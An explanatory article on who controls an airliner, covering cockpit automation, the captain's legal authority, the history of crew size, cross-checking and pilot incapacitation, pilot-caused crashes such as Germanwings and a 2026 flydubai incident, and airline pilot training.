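# Pilots, automation and artificial intelligence in the airliner cockpit: who is in control

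## What pilots and automation do on an airline flight, and what "in control" means

Nearly every airliner in service has two pilots, a captain and a first officer, or co-pilot. Aviation law calls the captain the pilot in command, who has final authority over the aircraft and is responsible for its safe operation. The pilots steer by hand for a small part of most flights, typically the take-off, the start of the climb and the last minutes before landing. For the rest of the flight they supervise automation. An autopilot moves the control surfaces, an autothrottle sets engine power, and a flight management system, the computer that holds the planned route, gives the autopilot its targets.

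Some manufacturers now propose that one pilot could manage the cruise alone, and researchers are developing software that learns from data and might advise the crew or do some of their work. Both ideas raise the question of who would be in control. Even in a cockpit without artificial intelligence (AI), "in control" has several meanings, and an aircraft can satisfy one but not another.

On each flight, one pilot is the pilot flying, who directs the flight path, and the other is the pilot monitoring, who checks it, talks to air traffic control and runs the checklists. These roles don't depend on rank. Captains and first officers commonly take turns, so a captain may spend a whole flight monitoring. *D-9 Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), a study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), divides the crew's work into four tasks: managing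 flight coordination, aircraft movement, the flight path and contingencies. Automation does much of the work of moving the aircraft and following the flight path, but far less of the coordination with people outside the aircraft or the decision-making when the plan stops working.

### The machines

In older airliners, the pilot's control column moves the control surfaces through cables and hydraulic valves. Fly-by-wire replaces this mechanical link with an electrical one. Sensors measure how the pilot moves the stick or column, and flight control computers calculate how far to move each surface. On an Airbus in normal flight, pulling back the sidestick commands a certain number of g, and the computers set the elevator angle needed to produce it at the current speed. When the pilot lets go, the aircraft roughly holds its path. The same computers can provide envelope protection, which resists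 or prevents commands that would stall, overspeed or overstress the aircraft. The Airbus A320 brought digital fly-by-wire into airline service in 1988, and most long-haul types designed since then have it. Fly-by-wire is separate from the autopilot and works all the time, so even when a pilot flies "by hand", software converts the pilot's inputs into movements of the control surfaces on the wing and tail.

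All of this is conventional automation, which follows rules written by engineers. Under a simplified rule for levelling off, the system might switch from climbing to holding altitude when the aircraft comes within a certain distance of the selected altitude, with that distance depending on the rate of climb. An engineer can trace the switch back to that rule and to the requirement behind it.

A machine-learned system has no such line. To build one that finds a runway in a camera picture, developers collect thousands of labelled pictures and let a training procedure adjust the numbers inside a neural network until its outputs match the labels. Nobody writes down what a runway looks like. The finished network can be as repeatable as an autopilot, because developers can freeze its numbers before it flies, and conventional automation can also surprise its users. But while an engineer can check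 the reasoning in the level-off rule directly, checking the network mostly means looking at its results on test pictures. Someone then has to argue that those pictures resemble what the camera will capture in service.

### From the gate to the cruise

The example here is a night flight of about thirteen hours from Singapore to London, on a British airline's twin-engined jet with only conventional automation. Because the flight is so long, the airline sends at least one extra pilot so that the crew can sleep in turns. Details vary by aircraft type and airline, but the division of work is broadly the same.

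The airline's planners work out a route, a fuel load and alternative airports before the crew arrives. The captain then has to accept the result. Under EASA's *Essential requirements for air operations* (2018), which form part of the EU's basic aviation law, nobody may begin a flight until the pilot in command is satisfied that the aircraft is airworthy, that its weight and balance are within limits and that the baggage and cargo are properly stowed. The international rules of the air, ICAO's *Annex 2* (2024), add a careful study of weather reports and forecasts, with thought for fuel and for what to do if the flight cannot go as planned. (ICAO is the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency whose standards national rules build on.)

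One pilot enters the route, winds and weights into the flight management system, and the other checks the entries against the flight plan. This cross-check matters because the computer will accept many wrong numbers that look plausible. Entering a weight that is tens of tonnes too low can lead the crew to use the wrong take-off speeds and engine power.

A pilot, usually the captain, steers the aircraft to the runway without automation, while the other pilot talks to the ground controller and reads the checklists. On current long-haul jets a pilot also flies the take-off by hand, while the autothrottle or the engine computers hold the calculated power. The pilot monitoring calls out the speeds, including V1, the speed by which the crew must have begun to stop if they are to abandon the take-off. Many airlines reserve the decision to abandon it for the captain, who keeps a hand on the thrust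 levers until V1 even when the first officer is flying. In that case, one pilot steers for thirty or forty seconds while the other decides whether to continue.

Once the aircraft is safely climbing, the pilot flying engages the autopilot and switches from moving the controls to choosing targets for it to follow. The pilot can leave the autopilot coupled to the route in the flight management system, or dial a heading, speed or altitude on a panel below the windscreen.

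Suppose a controller tells the flight to climb to 30,000 feet. The pilot monitoring reads the instruction back. The pilot flying sets 30,000 in the altitude window, and both pilots check it. The flight management system supplies a climb speed, the autothrottle sets climb power, and the autopilot raises or lowers the nose to hold the speed. Near the selected altitude, the autopilot levels the aircraft and the autothrottle reduces power. A strip at the top of each pilot's main display shows which modes are active. Both pilots should read it after every change, because the same knob can have different effects in different modes.

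During the cruise, the autopilot follows the stored route and the autothrottle holds the speed for hours with little intervention. The pilots compare the fuel on board with the plan at points along the way, stay in contact with each control centre in turn, and look for storms on the weather radar. As the aircraft burns fuel and gets lighter, the flight management system may show that a higher altitude would be more efficient. A pilot then has to ask the controller for it, wait for the answer and dial it in. Most of the judgement in a quiet cruise consists of people checking whether an option the computer has calculated is available and wise.

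### Landing in fog

The flight management system also calculates where the descent should start, but the aircraft will stay level until a pilot sets a lower altitude. London has fog this morning, and visibility along the runway is about 150 metres. No pilot can land by eye in that, so the crew prepares an automatic landing.

Transmitters beside the runway send out two radio beams, one marking the centreline and the other the descent slope. The pilot flying arms the approach mode, and the autopilot steers the aircraft onto the beams when it reaches them. Two or three autopilot channels, depending on the aircraft type, now run in parallel so that the system can detect a fault in one. The essential requirements that EASA publishes limit the captain's discretion at this stage. A crew flying on instruments must not continue an approach below certain heights, or past a certain position, if the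 visibility does not meet the prescribed criteria.

Close to the ground, a radio altimeter measures the height above the runway. At around fifty feet the autopilot begins to raise the nose for touchdown and the autothrottle brings the engines to idle. After touchdown the autopilot keeps the aircraft on the centreline beam, and automatic brakes slow it at a rate the crew selected. The pilots apply reverse thrust, disconnect the autopilot at low speed and taxi to the gate.

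The effect of a fault during an automatic landing depends on the aircraft's system. A "fail-operational" system can complete the landing after a single failure below a set height. A "fail-passive" system leaves the aircraft steady after a failure but cannot complete the landing. If the crew cannot see enough of the runway to land manually, they must go around, which means adding power, climbing away and trying again or flying elsewhere.

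### Who is in control at fifty feet

During an automatic landing in low visibility, the autopilot starts to raise the nose a few seconds before the wheels touch the runway. At that moment, at least five statements about who is in control are true, and they name different parties.

The captain holds *legal command*, and would still hold it if the first officer were the pilot flying. The autopilot is *directing the flight path*, as its computers time the flare and move the control surfaces. The pilot flying set this up minutes earlier by choosing the approach and arming the mode, so a person also directs the path, but indirectly.

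Both pilots are *supervising*. One watches the instruments and calls out any deviation, while the other looks for the first runway lights. The controller supervises more narrowly, keeping other aircraft and vehicles clear of the runway and of areas where they would disturb the radio beams.

Either pilot can *override* the system, meaning stop or reverse what it is doing in time to affect the outcome. How useful this is depends on what the pilots can see. A pilot can disconnect the autopilot with a press of the thumb, but cannot then land by hand without seeing the runway. In thick fog, the useful override is the go-around, which is available only until the crew selects reverse thrust on the runway, after which the aircraft has to stop.

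Being in control can also mean *answering for the result*. The captain answers for the flight to the airline and the authorities. If the aircraft runs off the runway, investigators will also want to hear from those who designed and maintained the autopilot, ran the beam transmitters and approved the airline for landings in fog, and several of them may be liable.

Airlines routinely accept this arrangement, though at fifty feet nobody on board is steering and the pilots can intervene with only one manoeuvre. Its safety depends on equipment that has passed demanding tests, a crew trained for the failures, and strict conditions for starting the approach. So the claim that "the pilots remain in control" is too vague to test until its author says which meaning of control is intended. If a machine-learned system replaced the autopilot here, the captain would still have legal command, but the pilots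 might be much less able to supervise and override the system, because both tasks depend on recognising a wrong output within seconds.

### What the law means by command

Of the five, legal command is the easiest to pin down because it has a written definition. ICAO defines the pilot-in-command as the pilot whom the operator, or the owner in private flying, designates as being in command and charged with the safe conduct of the flight. This pilot is responsible for operating the aircraft by the rules of the air "whether manipulating the controls or not", and has "final authority as to the disposition of the aircraft while in command". A captain can therefore be in command while a first officer flies, and the definition did not have to change to cover a captain monitoring an autopilot. These rules apply without exception over the high seas, and elsewhere to the extent that they do not conflict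 with the rules of the country being overflown.

The EU copied the sentence on final authority word for word into its own rules of the air, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 923/2012* (2012). The essential requirements published by EASA go further, making the pilot in command responsible for the safety of everyone and everything on board and giving that pilot authority to issue all commands and take any appropriate action to secure it. The EU's air operations rules, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 965/2012* (2012), set out more detailed duties and call the captain of an airline flight the "commander". In the version that the United Kingdom kept after leaving the EU, the commander is responsible for the people and cargo from the time the commander boards the aircraft until the commander leaves it after the flight, including any time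 spent asleep.

In the United States, the corresponding rule is section 91.3 of eCFR's *Title 14*, the government's online edition of its aviation regulations. It makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft's operation and "the final authority" on it.

All these texts let the captain break rules when safety requires it, but on different terms. ICAO permits a departure from the rules of the air only where circumstances make it "absolutely necessary in the interests of safety". Under the American provision in the eCFR, a captain facing an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action may deviate from any rule in that part of the regulations, to the extent the emergency requires. The captain must then send a written report if the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks for one.

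In Europe, this permission becomes a duty. EASA requires the captain to take any action he or she considers necessary in an emergency that endangers the aircraft or the people on board, and to notify the local authority without delay if the action breaks local regulations or procedures. The European rule also depends on what the captain considers necessary at the time, while ICAO's wording seems to leave more room to question afterwards whether breaking the rules was really unavoidable.

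### Controllers, dispatchers and the first officer

Even with final authority, a captain needs a clearance to fly in controlled airspace. ICAO defines a clearance as authorization to proceed under conditions that an air traffic control unit specifies. The controller can see the traffic, little or none of which is visible to the captain, but learns the state of the aircraft only from the crew by radio. Crews therefore usually follow clearances. If they cannot do so safely, they say "unable" and ask for another, and they depart from a clearance without asking only when there is no time. Nothing in the rules of the air relieves the captain of the duty to avoid a collision, including by following the commands of the on-board collision-avoidance system.

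The airline has most of its power before departure, when it writes the operations manual and chooses the captain. Under the UK Civil Aviation Authority's rule *ORO.FC.105 Designation as pilot‑in‑command/commander*, an airline may designate as captain only a pilot who has the experience its manual specifies, has adequate knowledge of the route and airports and, if promoted from co-pilot in a multi-pilot operation, has completed a command course.

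Many airlines also employ dispatchers, who plan flights and follow them from the ground. American rules make the captain and dispatcher of a scheduled airline flight jointly responsible for planning and releasing it, so both must agree before it departs. Once the flight is airborne, the dispatcher can send information and advice, and the airline can send instructions, but none of these is permission from air traffic control. If headquarters asks the London flight to divert to Manchester, the commander is still responsible for getting a clearance, where one applies, before changing the flight plan, under EASA's *CAT.OP.MPA.100 Use of air traffic services*.

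On paper, the captain has almost complete authority over the first officer. A US rule for airline flights, section 121.533 (Government Printing Office [GPO], 2013), gives the captain full control and authority "without limitation" over other crew members and their duties during flight time, even if the captain lacks the certificates to perform those duties. A first officer who is the pilot flying directs the flight path with the captain's permission, and the captain can take back the controls at any time. A first officer who sees the captain making a mistake has a duty to speak up, and airlines train crews to do so, but the law gives the first officer no power to overrule the captain.

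### When the captain is asleep

A captain can leave the cockpit to rest in a bunk during a long flight because the rules separate command from what they call the conduct of the flight. The UK CAA's *ORO.FC.A.201 In-flight relief of flight crew members* allows the commander to delegate the conduct of the flight to another qualified commander at any stage. Above flight level 200, roughly 20,000 feet, the delegate may instead be a pilot with an airline transport pilot licence, training and checks on the aircraft type, up-to-date recurrent training and knowledge of the route. A captain who has delegated to such a pilot must therefore return, or have another qualified commander take over, before the aircraft descends through that level.

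A relief pilot who takes over also gains emergency authority. Under the British version of the air operations rules, the commander or the pilot who has the conduct of the flight must take any necessary action in an emergency, and may deviate from rules to do so. But the commander remains responsible for everyone on board throughout. For several hours, the captain may hold legal command, and may have to answer for the result, while other people direct, supervise and stand ready to override.

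A similar split can occur inside the cockpit on an ordinary two-pilot flight. European guidance allows "controlled rest", in which one pilot naps while the other flies. Rutten and colleagues report that the rest should last at most 45 minutes and be followed by a 20-minute recovery period, during which that pilot should not be given control of the aircraft. If the captain is the one napping, the person with final authority may be unfit to exercise it for a little over an hour, unless something goes wrong and the other pilot wakes him or her early.

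The handover is then critical, and regulators have been slow to specify what it should involve. EASA's *Requirements for relief pilots* (2014) proposed new rules to address what the agency called "regulatory gaps" in operations with extra pilots, partly in response to a safety recommendation from the French accident investigation board, the BEA. More than ten years later, Rutten and colleagues found no European rule or guidance on how pilots should brief each other when they change over on a flight with extra crew. For controlled rest, they found guidance to hold an adequate briefing beforehand and an appropriate one afterwards, but nothing on what either should contain.

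## Why there are two pilots

Separate rules govern how many pilots an airliner must be designed for and how many the airline must put on board. The American design rule, section 25.1523 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Minimum flight crew* (2011), requires a crew "sufficient for safe operation" rather than a specific number. Sufficiency depends on each member's workload, how easily each can reach and use the controls, and the kind of flying the aircraft is approved for. The Code's *Pt. 25, App. D* (2011) sets out the criteria, dividing the work into six functions: controlling the flight path, avoiding collisions, navigating, communicating, running the engines and systems, and making command decisions. It lists ten further factors, including the effort of diagnosing a fault, the need for a crew member to leave the seat, and the incapacitation of a pilot.

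The operating rule for US airlines, section 121.385 of the Code of Federal Regulations (*Composition of flight crew*), sets the minimum at two pilots and requires the airline to name one of them as pilot in command. An airline cannot count one person twice where the rules call for two licensed functions. Section 135.99, which has the same title, requires smaller commercial operators to have a second in command on any aircraft with ten or more passenger seats. Europe's design standard uses much the same wording as the American one. For flight on instruments or at night, the EU's air operations rules require two pilots in every jet and in every turboprop with more than nine passenger seats.

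A manufacturer proposes the crew size and then has to show that it works. The FAA's *Minimum Flightcrew* (1993), an advisory circular on how to do this, describes trials in bad weather and busy airspace, with equipment failures and long working days. But approval is most often based on comparison with an older cockpit that has a good service record. This comparison suits gradual change but is less useful when automation or the pilots' duties change a great deal, because the older cockpit is then a poor guide. The circular also acknowledges that the state of the art relied on structured subjective evaluations, in which experienced pilots judge how hard the work is.

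Where the operating rule requires at least two pilots, the manufacturer must also show that if one becomes totally incapacitated at any point in a flight, the rest of the crew can still land safely. One pilot can therefore land a modern two-pilot airliner, at least under the conditions tested. But the demonstration covers flying alone only as an emergency that follows a rare event. If the operating rule were changed to allow one pilot, the incapacitation requirement, as now written, would no longer apply.

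The FAA noted in the same circular that the design rules do not specifically forbid a single-pilot airliner. It said it had been reluctant to approve one because of the consequences of pilot incapacitation and the accident record.

### From three to two

A long-haul airliner of the late 1940s might carry two pilots, a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer. Better radios and navigation equipment made the radio operator and the navigator unnecessary. The flight engineer stayed longer, managing the fuel, electrical power, hydraulics, cabin pressure and engines from a side panel. From 1948 American rules required a flight engineer on four-engined airliners above 80,000 pounds. In 1965 workload replaced weight as the test of whether an airliner needed a flight engineer, which made it possible for larger jets to fly with only two pilots.

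Crew size remained a labour dispute as well as a safety question. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main pilots' union in the United States, says in *Aviation's Safeguard* that the first Boeing 737s flew with a flight engineer, partly because of the union's policy. ALPA argued that an extra person would help if a pilot fell ill or the workload rose suddenly, as in a diversion or an instrument failure. It makes the same arguments today for keeping the second pilot.

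The dispute reached a crisis over the DC-9-80, a stretched twin-jet that McDonnell Douglas had designed for two pilots. As The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* reported, an agreement with the union averted a walkout in March 1981, and a presidential task force followed. It had to recommend whether two people could safely operate the new generation of jets and whether certifying those jets was consistent with the government's legal duty to promote safety.

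The President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement (1981) concluded in July that a crew of two was safe on the DC-9-80 and that the FAA had acted properly in certifying the aircraft. One reason was that two-pilot jets such as the earlier DC-9, which airlines had flown since the 1960s, had an accident record no worse than that of jets with three crew members. The other was that simpler systems and automatic monitoring had eliminated much of the flight engineer's work, so a third person had no obvious job on an aircraft designed for two.

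The verdict affected other aircraft types too. Boeing had been building its 767 with an engineer's station but switched to a two-pilot cockpit, and by 1989 even a new version of the 747 needed only two pilots. Airline accident rates kept falling, though so much else improved in those decades that the trend cannot show the effect of crew size. The large rise in accidents that some opponents had feared did not happen.

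Removing the flight engineer is an imperfect precedent for removing a pilot. Machines took over a specialist's routine tasks, and the two remaining pilots could each fly and land the aircraft. If one of them is removed, nobody on board can take over from the other.

### Sharing the work

With two pilots, one can fly while the other deals with everything else. If an engine catches fire just after take-off, the pilot flying keeps the aircraft climbing at the right speed while the pilot monitoring silences the alarm, reads the checklist and talks to the controller. Both confirm which engine has failed before either shuts it down. A single pilot would have to do these tasks one at a time or divide attention between them.

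NASA and the FAA tested how much the second pilot matters by having airline pilots fly a motion simulator in different crew arrangements, both in normal flights and with system failures. Pilots who flew alone reported significantly more work and rated their own performance and the safety of the flight lower. Yet pilots in every arrangement overcame the failures. The researchers, quoted by Werfelman (2018) for the Flight Safety Foundation, an independent safety body, concluded that the adaptability of human pilots was instrumental in the recoveries, including those with a single pilot.

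So the second pilot gave the crew more margin, but wasn't essential to surviving those failures. It's harder to say how much that margin is worth, because a simulator study of a few dozen pilots could easily miss a difference that shows up once in ten thousand emergencies, and its participants know that something will probably go wrong. ALPA, which has an interest in the answer, cites research showing that two-pilot crews also hold the flight path more accurately than reduced crews.

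A second pilot also creates some work. The pilots have to brief each other, agree on a plan and keep each other informed, and in a very short emergency there may be no time for that. A second pilot helps most with problems that last several minutes and involve more than one task.

### Catching mistakes

A cross-check is most useful when the two pilots are unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose pilots make 100 data-entry mistakes and a second pilot catches 90% of them, leaving ten. If a third person catches 90% of those, one remains.

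Now suppose that 20 of the 100 mistakes come from something both pilots share, such as a wrong figure on the loading document or a misleading display. The second pilot checks the entry against the same wrong information, finds that they agree, and catches only 10% of these mistakes. The second pilot still misses 8 of the other 80 mistakes, but also misses 18 of the shared 20, making 26. The table shows what happens if the airline then tries to improve the check.

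| Check (illustrative figures) | Mistakes missed if none are shared | Mistakes missed if 20 are shared |
|---|---|---|
| Second pilot catches 90% of unshared mistakes | 10 | 26 |
| Second pilot catches 99% of unshared mistakes | 1 | about 19 |
| Second pilot and a third person each catch 90% of unshared mistakes | 1 | 17 |

Being more careful and adding people both help far less when the mistakes are shared. An independent source of information, such as a separate estimate of the aircraft's weight, would directly reduce the 18.

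Extra pilots can fail to catch even a simple mistake. In March 2009 an Emirates Airbus A340 left Melbourne with four pilots on board. One of them had entered a take-off weight of 262.9 tonnes in the performance computer instead of 362.9, and nobody caught the error in the later checks. The aircraft took off with too little thrust, struck its tail on the runway and hit equipment beyond the runway's end before climbing away and returning safely.

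A cross-check can also fail after a pilot has noticed the problem. On 27 March 1977 two Boeing 747s, one from KLM and one from Pan Am, were on the same foggy runway in Tenerife. The KLM captain, a senior instructor, began to advance the throttles, and his first officer pointed out they had no clearance from air traffic control. The captain stopped and told him to ask for one. The controller then gave them a route to follow after take-off but did not give them permission to take off. The captain then started the take-off roll.

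The flight engineer had heard the radio exchanges with the Pan Am aircraft and asked whether it was clear of the runway. The captain answered with an emphatic yes, and nobody challenged him further. The collision killed 583 people, still the most in any aviation accident. Overlapping radio calls and ambiguous phrases contributed, so the captain's standing was only part of the cause. But the crew had questioned him twice within about two minutes, and he stopped only the first time.

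The crew of United Airlines flight 173 had much more time. On 28 December 1978 their DC-8 was approaching Portland, Oregon, when they noticed a problem with the landing gear. The captain circled for about an hour to work on the problem and prepare the cabin. The first officer and the flight engineer both mentioned the fuel, but neither made him understand how urgent the shortage had become. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed in a suburb, killing ten of the 189 people on board.

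The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the captain had failed to monitor the fuel and to respond to what his crew told him about it. It said the other crew members had contributed to the accident by failing either to grasp how critical the fuel situation was or to get their concern across. Both this aircraft and the KLM 747 had a third crew member in the cockpit, the position the union later fought to keep.

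In 1979 the NTSB recommended that airlines train captains to involve their crews and train other crew members to be more assertive. NASA held a workshop for the industry the same year, and United began a full training programme in 1981. This training, now called crew resource management, teaches crews to use everyone's information, speak up and share work. A captain is expected to brief the plan and invite corrections. A first officer who is worried is expected to state the problem, propose an action and become more direct if the captain doesn't respond. The captain still has final authority but should listen to the crew before using it.

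It is hard to prove whether the training prevents accidents, because accidents are rare and airlines introduced the training alongside many other improvements. Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 studies in 2001 and found that crews generally liked the training, learned from it and often behaved differently afterwards. They could not establish its effect on safety.

In 1994 the NTSB published a study of 37 major US airline accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the crew's actions had played a part. It counted 302 errors, 70 of which were failures to monitor or challenge another crew member's error. At least one such failure occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents. The captain was the pilot flying in more than 80% of the accidents, although captains and first officers commonly share the flying about equally.

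The study looked only at flights that ended in accidents, leaving out every flight on which a pilot spoke up and the crew fixed the problem. Its figures therefore describe how cross-checking fails, but they don't mean that pilots miss 84% of each other's mistakes. The captain's share suggests that first officers find it harder to correct captains than the reverse, though captains may also choose to fly the more difficult approaches themselves. Among the accidents for which the NTSB had data on the crew's recent history, 73% happened on the first day the pilots flew together. That fits the idea that speaking up is harder with a stranger, but the data covered fewer than half of the accidents.

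All of this is about one person checking another. Watching a machine that is nearly always right leads to different lapses, and the second pilot may have the same ones as the first.

### When a pilot falls ill

Aviation doctors use a standard calculation, known as the 1% rule, to work out how much illness a two-pilot crew can tolerate. It starts from a target of no more than one fatal accident from all causes in ten million flying hours. Pilots' medical incapacitation may account for a hundredth of that, or one fatal accident in a billion hours. The medical examiner then has to judge how likely an individual pilot can be to suffer sudden incapacitation without breaking that limit.

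Take a pilot with a 1% chance of incapacitation over the next year. A year has 8,760 hours, and illness can strike in any of them, so the chance in a given hour is

0.01 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 1.1 in a million.

On a one-hour flight, perhaps six minutes around take-off and landing are so critical that a sudden collapse could cause a crash before the other pilot reacts. That is 10% of the flight, which brings the figure down to 1.1 in ten million. The rule then assumes that the other pilot fails to take over successfully in one case out of a hundred, even in those minutes:

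1.1 in a million × 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 1.1 in a billion.

This is roughly the target, so 1% a year became the usual limit for flying in a two-pilot crew. Some specialists have argued for 2%.

The calculation is for one pilot's illness, but either pilot can fall ill, so an aircraft whose pilots were both at the limit would face about 2.3 fatal accidents in a billion hours from this cause. The risk per hour is much lower on a long flight, such as the thirteen-hour flight from Singapore to London, because the critical minutes are less than 1% of the time. The risk per take-off and landing stays about the same.

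With a single pilot and nothing able to take over, the last two factors no longer apply. A lasting incapacitation would be fatal at any stage of the flight, so the risk returns to 1.1 in a million per hour. Over 100 million flying hours, on the order of a year's airline traffic worldwide, there would be about 114 fatal accidents with single pilots at the 1% limit, compared with about 0.2 with two such pilots. Proposals to fly with one pilot therefore depend on a machine that can detect and deal with incapacitation.

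Most airline pilots are healthier than the limit requires. Sally Evans and Sally-Ann Radcliffe put the annual incapacitation rate among British professional pilots in 2004 at about 0.25%, including events away from work. In the United States, Charles DeJohn and colleagues at the FAA found 47 airline flights between 1993 and 1998 on which a pilot became incapacitated or impaired for medical reasons, a rate of 0.58 per million flight hours. With two pilots on each flight, that is about 0.29 per million hours for each pilot, equivalent to an annual rate of about 0.25%. The rates match so closely partly by luck, because the two studies counted different things, but both are well below the limit.

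The assumption that the other pilot nearly always copes is harder to test, but figures from the FAA's 1993 circular seem to support it strongly. Between January 1980 and July 1989, US airlines had 51 pilot incapacitations, and in every case the other pilot recovered the aircraft normally. Over the same period, private and other general flying had 262 incapacitations and 180 deaths, with all the deaths in single-pilot operation. Smaller commercial operators had 32 incapacitations and 32 deaths, again all with one pilot.

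The contrast probably exaggerates the value of the second pilot. The circular took its general-flying figures from NTSB accident data, which can omit cases in which a private pilot felt faint but landed safely. Private pilots also meet less demanding medical standards and often fly aircraft with little automation. A run of 51 successes cannot confirm a failure rate of 1%, because a true rate of nearly 6% would still produce such a run about one time in twenty. DeJohn and colleagues recorded two nonfatal accidents among 47 flights, or about 4%.

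Gradual incapacitation is harder for the other pilot to notice than a collapse at the controls, because a colleague who has had a small stroke may still sit upright and answer vaguely. Many airlines therefore teach that if a pilot fails to respond properly to two successive calls, the other should assume incapacitation and take control. Standard callouts also help, because they give each pilot frequent chances to notice that the other has missed one.

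As with cross-checking, the calculation doesn't hold if both pilots fail for the same reason. In August 2005 a Helios Airways Boeing 737 failed to pressurise as it climbed out of Cyprus. Lack of oxygen incapacitated both pilots, the autopilot kept flying the aircraft until the fuel ran out, and all 121 people on board died. Airlines reduce some shared risks, such as by having pilots eat different meals, but a second pilot doesn't protect against a loss of cabin pressure that affects both.

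### When a pilot is the danger

The 1% rule also assumes that a failing pilot is passive. In May 2010 the captain of an Air India Express Boeing 737 left his co-pilot alone at the controls. According to The National's *Panicking co-pilot put Air India Express jet into steep dive*, investigators found that the co-pilot accidentally triggered a dive while readjusting his seat, then panicked and kept pushing the nose down. The captain returned to the cockpit more than 20 seconds later and had to pull on the controls against him. The aircraft levelled off less than a minute after the dive began.

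On 24 March 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 deliberately flew an Airbus A320 into a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. He had been alone in the cockpit since the captain stepped out, and he kept the captain from returning. The captain still had legal command but could not control the aircraft or override the co-pilot.

French investigators at the BEA found that the co-pilot had a mental disorder with psychotic symptoms, and that a doctor had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment about two weeks earlier. Neither he nor the doctors treating him told the airline or the licensing authority. The 1% rule depends on medical information that a pilot may have strong reasons to hide, including fear of losing their career. The EU has since required airlines to assess pilots psychologically before they start flying for the company and to give pilots access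 to a support programme.

Within days of the Germanwings crash, EASA recommended that two authorised people be in the cockpit at all times. When a pilot left, a flight attendant would usually take their place. In 2016 the agency let airlines decide after assessing the risks, and the Lufthansa group, which owned Germanwings, dropped the practice in 2017. A flight attendant could raise the alarm or let the other pilot back in, but could not check the flying or take over, and having more people go in and out of the cockpit created a security risk.

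The most recent case is flydubai flight FZ1073, from Dubai to Tel Aviv on 30 September 2026. The public account comes mainly from prosecutors in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and remains an allegation. *UAE Attorney-General announces updates on investigation into the flydubai flight FZ1073 incident* (2026), a statement carried by the state news agency WAM on 9 October, alleges that the co-pilot attacked the captain in the cockpit as part of a planned suicide attack using the aircraft, and that the captain resisted and tried to call for help. The Attorney-General also said that the co-pilot had confessed with his lawyer present and had claimed to have acted alone, a claim investigators were still checking.

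Two other pilots were on board because they were due to fly the aircraft back to Dubai. One of them noticed something wrong at the cockpit door, went in and, with help from a cabin crew member and several passengers, rescued the injured captain and restrained the co-pilot. According to WAM, the return flight's captain and co-pilot then regained control, diverted and landed safely at Tabuk in Saudi Arabia. Arab News' *Flydubai resumes flights to Israel halted after September pilot crash attempt* (2026) reports that 174 people were on board.

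Early reports were less clear about who had done what. The summary of Associated Press' *Inside FlyDubai's 4-hour ordeal* (2026), published the day after the flight, credited passengers with regaining control and landing. The airline agrees with the prosecutors that on-duty crew travelling on the flight secured and diverted the aircraft, according to Khaleej Times' *Flydubai says working with Israeli authorities to resume Dubai-Tel Aviv flights* (2026). Passengers appear to have been important in the struggle, but other pilots flew the aircraft to safety.

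A completed safety investigation could show much that the criminal case may not, such as how long nobody was flying the aircraft and what the automation did during that time. Saudi Arabia had opened one, according to three people close to the matter cited on 7 October in *Exclusive-Saudi Arabia launches air safety probe into flydubai incident, sources say* (Lampert, Hepher and colleagues, 2026). Such investigations are not mandatory after a deliberate act. When flydubai resumed flights to Israel on 3 December, Arab News was still relying on the UAE's account of the motive.

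If that account is right, having two pilots both created the danger and provided the first defence against it, because a second pilot has access to the controls but can also resist an attacker. On the Germanwings flight, the other pilot was outside the cockpit. On flydubai flight FZ1073, he was inside but injured, and the spare crew who took over were on board only because of the airline's schedule. An ordinary flight has no spare crew, so FZ1073 is weak evidence that two pilots are enough to stop a determined attacker. The incident better supports the view that someone else on board has to be able to fly.

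Screening offers only partial protection. According to the Attorney-General, the co-pilot held a valid licence and a certificate of good conduct and had passed flydubai's other checks, none of which revealed extremist views or any intention to attack. Israel has since tightened its vetting of foreign airline crews. Carsten Spohr, the head of Lufthansa, said after the flight that aviation could not achieve absolute safety and security, according to *Vụ tấn công trên máy bay flydubai* in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong.

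## How training makes a pilot fit to be held responsible

A captain is responsible for everyone on board, which is fair only if the captain can do the job. Philosophers call this principle "ought implies can". Applied to work, it means we should hold people responsible for a task only if they have the training and the means to do it.

In 1968 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated the many meanings of "responsible" with a story about a sea captain who got drunk and lost his ship. The captain was responsible for the ship because he had been appointed to that role. Hart used a separate term, capacity-responsibility, for the ability to understand what a duty requires and to act on it. He was thinking of ordinary powers of reasoning and self-control. An airline pilot also needs trained skills, and an airline could appoint someone to the role without having taught them those skills.

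People can be held responsible for failing at a task they lacked the skill to do. In 1971 an English court held a learner driver to the standard of a competent one, so that the instructor she had injured could claim on the insurance. Someone who knowingly takes a job they lack the skill for also deserves blame for taking it. But if a pilot reasonably believed their training was adequate and it wasn't, much of the blame moves to whoever trained, tested and employed them. Passing a test isn't enough to make a pilot responsible, because the pilot must be able to do the task when it's needed, perhaps years later, when tired and taken by surprise.

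### From first licence to captain

Airline pilots usually start in light aircraft and work towards a commercial licence, which lets them fly for pay, and an instrument rating, which lets them fly in cloud. After that, the American and European routes differ.

In the United States, a first officer at a scheduled airline must hold an airline transport pilot (ATP) certificate, the highest grade of licence, which normally takes 1,500 hours of flying. Congress ordered this in 2010 and the FAA's *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013) put it into effect. Before then, regional airlines commonly hired pilots with as few as 250 hours, according to *How the 1,500-Hour Rule Transformed Airline Safety* (Perkinson, 2026), an article for the pilots' union ALPA. The 1,500 hours must include 500 of cross-country flying, 250 in command, 100 at night and 75 on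 instruments. Many pilots build up their hours by teaching others to fly. Pilots also take a course of 30 hours in the classroom and 10 in simulators, which covers bad weather, high altitudes and working in a crew.

A restricted airline transport pilot certificate, which is enough for most first officers, requires 750 flight hours for military pilots, 1,000 for graduates of approved four-year aviation programs and 1,250 for graduates of two-year ones.

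In Europe, a pilot can join an airline with about 200 hours, after passing the theory exams for the airline licence and taking a course in working as a crew. The multi-crew pilot licence, which ICAO introduced in 2006, moves more of the training into simulators. Trainees practise in two-pilot crews from early on, and often spend fewer than 100 hours in a real aircraft. At first, the licence lets them fly airliners only as co-pilots.

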